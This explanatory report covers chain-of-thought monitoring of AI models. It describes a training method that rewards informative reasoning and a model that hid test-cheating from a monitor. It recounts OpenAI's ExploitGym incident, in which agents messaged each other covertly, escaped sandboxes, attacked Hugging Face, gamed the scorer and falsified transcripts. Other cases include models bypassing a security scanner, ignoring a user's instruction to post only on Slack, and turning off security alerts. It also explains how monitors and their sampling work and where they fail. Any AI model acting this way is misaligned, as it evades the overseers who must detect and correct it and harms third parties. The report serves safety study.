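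For each question, the model writes several chains and an answer after each. The reward for one chain compares how likely its answer is after that chain with how likely the same answer is on average after all of them:

reward = (1 ÷ length of answer) × [ln *p*(answer after its own chain) − ln(average *p*(answer after each chain))]

Suppose the model that compares job applicants writes four chains, each followed by a one-token recommendation. If "second" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 after each of the other three, the average is 0.45 and the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.69. But if the model has already decided based on the name, "second" has a probability of 0.9 after every chain, so the average is also 0.9 and the reward is zero. Training therefore favours chains that affect the answer. An honest chain also gets no reward if the question has only one plausible answer,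 so the method provides little training signal on easy questions.

A model could cheat by inventing a code, for instance by writing "apple" whenever it was about to recommend the second applicant. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for drawing different answers from a given chain than the original model would. The original model learned its words from people, so "apple" would not lead it to recommend the second applicant. The researchers also concentrate the reward on the least informative chains, so that the model can't score well just by improving chains that were already good.

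They first applied the method to the shortened chains of GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to shortening, raising the average from 3.48 to about 3.66, but it added back a fifth of the tokens that shortening had removed. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability and added back more than a quarter of the removed tokens.

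A harder experiment used a smaller model that had learned to pass the programming tests it could see while failing hidden ones. Because its training included a monitor, the model had also learned to keep this behavior out of its chain of thought.

| | Before | Without the penalty for changed meanings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that really solved the problem | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
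| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would have missed about 851 cases of cheating before the training and 167 after the full method. Most of this improvement came from the model cheating less often, which Anwar and colleagues call "replacement". They use "revelation" for cases where the model behaves as before but its chain of thought reveals more of the cheating. If the model had kept cheating at the old rate, the monitor would still have missed about 540 cases. The drop in cheating is welcome, but the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained.

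A model trained to write informative chains of thought might also learn to control them. The researchers found no meaningful change in controllability on the science questions after accounting for chain length, but they accept that no training objective can guarantee this. The method also doesn't address a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, so a model could write better chains while becoming more capable without them.

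### Smaller models that write more

OpenAI found that a smaller model that writes for longer is sometimes as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, but it can cost more to run.

The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while one with 40 billion needs 8,000. The smaller model uses 60% more computing (40 × 8,000 = 320,000 units, against 100 × 2,000 = 200,000). The user also waits for four times as many tokens, although each one comes faster. A company that handles millions of requests would notice both the extra computing and the wait, and a competitor that accepted less readable reasoning could charge less.

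Some problems will also be too hard for the smaller model, however long it writes. A developer might use the larger model for those and the smaller one for the rest, but the hardest problems are often where overseers most want to see the reasoning.

Longer chains of thought during training may not make models easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues found that letting models write more during reinforcement learning could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend on how the model learned to use the extra length.

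### What developers can promise

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has gone further and promised not to train its frontier models' chains of thought directly. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has also promised to report controllability in its system cards.

A company can break such a promise by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in the models' monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading and is working on better internal checks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that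 the mistake would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

Outsiders can judge a case like this only if the developer tells them about it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create and publish standard monitorability tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that they disclose four things: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much the chain of thought helps them do it. It also recommends giving outside researchers access to the chains of thought. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

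Disclosure would show that readability was declining but would not stop the decline. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits to how capable their models can become before monitoring catches up. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects AI to help with the research needed to reach it, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

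This proposal addresses the cause that the other remedies don't, but it also requires the largest sacrifice, because a company that kept to the limit would have to hold back a better model. It might do so if it could verify that its main competitors were doing the same. Perplexity is at least a single number, but it depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal dataset. Developers would first have to agree on a common test, keep its text out of their training data and let someone else run it.

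## Whether reading the reasoning has prevented harm

Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading reasoning models' chains of thought has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour. But detecting misbehaviour in a test doesn't prevent harm, and clear cases of prevented harm are harder to find. In the best-documented real incident, OpenAI's agents wrote down much of what they were doing, but no monitor was reading it.

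### Messages without a reader

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents did this between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

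The chains of thought were mostly in hurried but understandable English. One agent wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and then carried on. The posts on the board were harder to read, because the agents wrote them as folder names full of capitals, underscores and abbreviations. Many were still clear enough, including one in which an agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to extract some data.

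Even careful readers had trouble with some of the text. METR thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until its third visit to OpenAI, when it learned that this was an agent's name. The agents also called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen a test answer in a way they thought disqualified them. A reader could learn this vocabulary from context, but a monitor that searched for words such as "steal" would miss it.

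METR and OpenAI also differ somewhat about the motive. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, although it also describes agents reasoning at length about the scorer. A developer would need to settle this question to fix the training, though not just to stop the attack.

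OpenAI had been monitoring the chains of thought in many of its large training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but it admits that it didn't run these monitors on the evaluations in this incident. The chains of thought were legible enough to have raised an alarm, so the problem was mainly that nobody read them.

### Four warnings

OpenAI staff did notice parts of what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI describes four main ones in its technical report on the incident:

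| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package server had gone down, and agents had gained control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
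| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the attack on 20 July |

The June warning is the most revealing. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the server as a message board. They understood much of what was happening but let the evaluation continue. A more readable chain of thought would not have changed that decision by itself.

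The warnings in June and July came from network activity, a server failure and the use of credentials. OpenAI does not say how the team noticed the message board in May. Hugging Face was the first to discover the attack on its systems, which it announced on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

### Whether a monitor would have stopped the attack

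OpenAI tested its current monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity of agents that had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and later breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach.

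This is encouraging, but the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Someone also has to act on an alert, and no one acted on the one in June.

OpenAI has therefore changed its rules for responding to alerts. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the evaluation if the system had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is also working on ways to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

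An AI agent can do a lot in thirty minutes. During the attack, one agent paused after writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A monitor that read only the earlier text might have concluded that the agent had decided against the attack. To catch the change, the monitor would have needed to keep reading both the agent's chain of thought and the messages sent to the agent, and someone would have had to act within minutes.

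The incident also shows little about how much the chain of thought adds to a record of the agents' actions. OpenAI has an "auto-review" model that examines proposed actions that need special permission. The company ran it on recordings of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. A monitor that never saw the chain of thought might therefore have been enough.

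The chain of thought could have provided an earlier warning, though. On 12 May, before an agent left the first note on the server, it wrote "Could communicate by uploading note". Stopping the agent then would have given OpenAI almost two months to deal with the problem. But the agent added that the idea probably wouldn't work, and agents consider many things they never do. If the monitor raised an alarm for every such idea, staff would soon ignore the alarms.

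Other misconduct may leave much less evidence in an agent's actions than the attack on Hugging Face did. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### What OpenAI learned by reading afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs, including their chains of thought. It found that cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Agents had also increasingly probed the systems around them, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

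In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original and copied it. In its chain of thought, the agent asked whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The copied answer earned a high reward, so training reinforced the cheating. Someone who had read this at the time could have closed the loophole before many more agents were rewarded for using it.

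Many of the agents in July had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer who had found this earlier could have removed the worst tasks or given the agents a way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for help or stop.

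The chains of thought were also useful because the record of actions was not always accurate. The agents tried to hide how they had obtained their answers, and some tampered with their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or records. Either way, the agents wrote very openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer, which they expected to check their work. OpenAI found little evidence that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers.

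### More text than people can read

At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read the 70,000 messages and files once, not counting the much longer chains of thought. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to examine the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

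The AI readers had particular trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with the logs, so METR combined the two categories. Either behaviour would justify an alarm, but combining them makes it harder to establish how common each was.

A live monitor has to do this work continuously. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI now divides it up:

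1. Probes on the model's activations flag anything that may be suspicious. OpenAI accepts some false alarms at this stage in order to miss less.
2. A language model reviews the flagged agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. If that model is also suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code to examine the evidence.

Serious cases then go to people. OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the first stage clears. This random check is good at finding misconduct spread across many agents, but less good at finding misconduct by a single agent. If the first stage missed one suspicious passage from each of 1,200 agents, the check would pick up about 60 of those passages. If it missed ten passages from one agent, the chance of the check picking up any of them would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Large training runs and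 internal coding work skip the first stage and go straight to the language model for review.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. It gives no rate of false alarms, but even a low one could take up a lot of staff time. If an evaluation ran 30,000 agents and the system wrongly sent one in 1,000 of them to human responders, there would be 30 false alarms. At half an hour each, the responders would need 15 hours to clear them, and under the new rule they might have to pause some harmless work.

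Agents that refuse to misbehave can also set off alarms. Some of the agents that found the message board wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to join. A crude monitor could flag them for discussing hacking, even though they had done nothing wrong. This mistake would have been useful, because anyone who investigated the alarm would have learned about the attack.

### Cases where monitoring led to action

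On the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a more successful response. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and it monitored what the model did. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions, so the company paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

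In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

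In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover private solutions to a problem. The model found a way past the scanner and stated, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing so.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the reasoning or the actions first alerted it to these problems. Anyone could see the GitHub submission without reading a chain of thought. In the scanner case, the comments to the user would have revealed the intention even if the chain of thought had been hidden. The pause is good evidence that watching a model and being able to stop it can limit harm, but it doesn't show that reading the reasoning was necessary.

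OpenAI then added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. The cases it considered minor included a model that tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing environments, with no good reason to do so. OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

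A later incident is stronger evidence that live monitoring can work. During training in September, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. If large training runs were already skipping the activation check, the first reviewer would have been a language model that read both the reasoning and the tool use. Even so, the attempt to reach the internet might have revealed the problem without the reasoning.

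### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

A monitor and a grader can be the same kind of language model reading the same chain of thought. The monitor's judgement goes to people who can investigate or stop the run, while the grader's is turned into a reward. A grader that penalises written plans to cheat can therefore teach a model to stop writing them down, as happened in Anwar and colleagues' cheating experiment.

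In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI recommends withholding a model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade monitoring.

The guidelines still call for penalties when a model tries to hack its test environment. In the copied software package case, a grader could check whether the agent had opened off-limits files and withhold the reward if so. The agent would have a reason to hide its actions from the grader, but no direct reason to keep its plan out of its chain of thought. The monitor could then read the chain of thought to find ways of cheating that the grader had missed.

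This separation is hard to maintain in practice. Redwood Research notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders. At Anthropic, this happened in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Rewards for the final output can also change the chain of thought, even when no grader sees it, and a new model may pick up less revealing habits from text written by an older one. Redwood therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing accidental grading.

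Even a small amount of grading could matter, because the training runs are so large. Redwood imagines a run of ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of it, and this changed their scores in 1% of those cases, the affected text would come to

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thinks OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning could have involved more training than almost any published experiment on how quickly such grading makes models hide their reasoning. OpenAI ran its own larger experiments and found no substantial effect on the properties it measured. But a model might stop mentioning rare, troubling goals long before those properties changed. Redwood guesses there is about a 3% chance that the accidental grading had an effect of this kind.

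Redwood thinks a monitor might catch the model even then, because the model would probably still write about a harmful action while carrying it out. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and might release the model, or train new ones on its output, without knowing anything was wrong.

### Monitoring in a safety case

OpenAI now wants to use safety cases when deciding whether to continue training a model or give more people access to it. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and rely on alignment training and containment as well as monitoring. Schulz's proposal gives written reasoning a larger role because it depends on showing that a model can't do anything dangerous without writing about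 it first.

During training, OpenAI is less confident that the model is aligned, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It also wants to keep the largest models off the live internet at this stage, and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. After release, when the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

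Controls of this kind can greatly reduce attacks without anyone reading the model's reasoning. After the July attack, OpenAI tested how often models attacked the systems around them during ExploitGym. Using the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the rate of attacks by more than a factor of 100. A monitor would then have far fewer attacks to catch, though the test covered only one kind of task.

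A safety case can't rely solely on the chain of thought if the model doesn't always write one. Financial Express reports that OpenAI found no chain of thought, only actions, in some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings. When Astra does write out its reasoning, what it reveals isn't always reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulated tests the model often recognised the limits of its task and went beyond them anyway.

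OpenAI therefore also runs fixed tests for known problems and observes models in real use. However, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a rare problem may not appear in months of ordinary work. The company also gives AI "auditors" a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors change the task, see what the model does and adapt their next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make them a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

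An audit can also test whether the monitors catch the misconduct it provokes and whether their alarms reach anyone. OpenAI has already seen an alarm fail after a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off.
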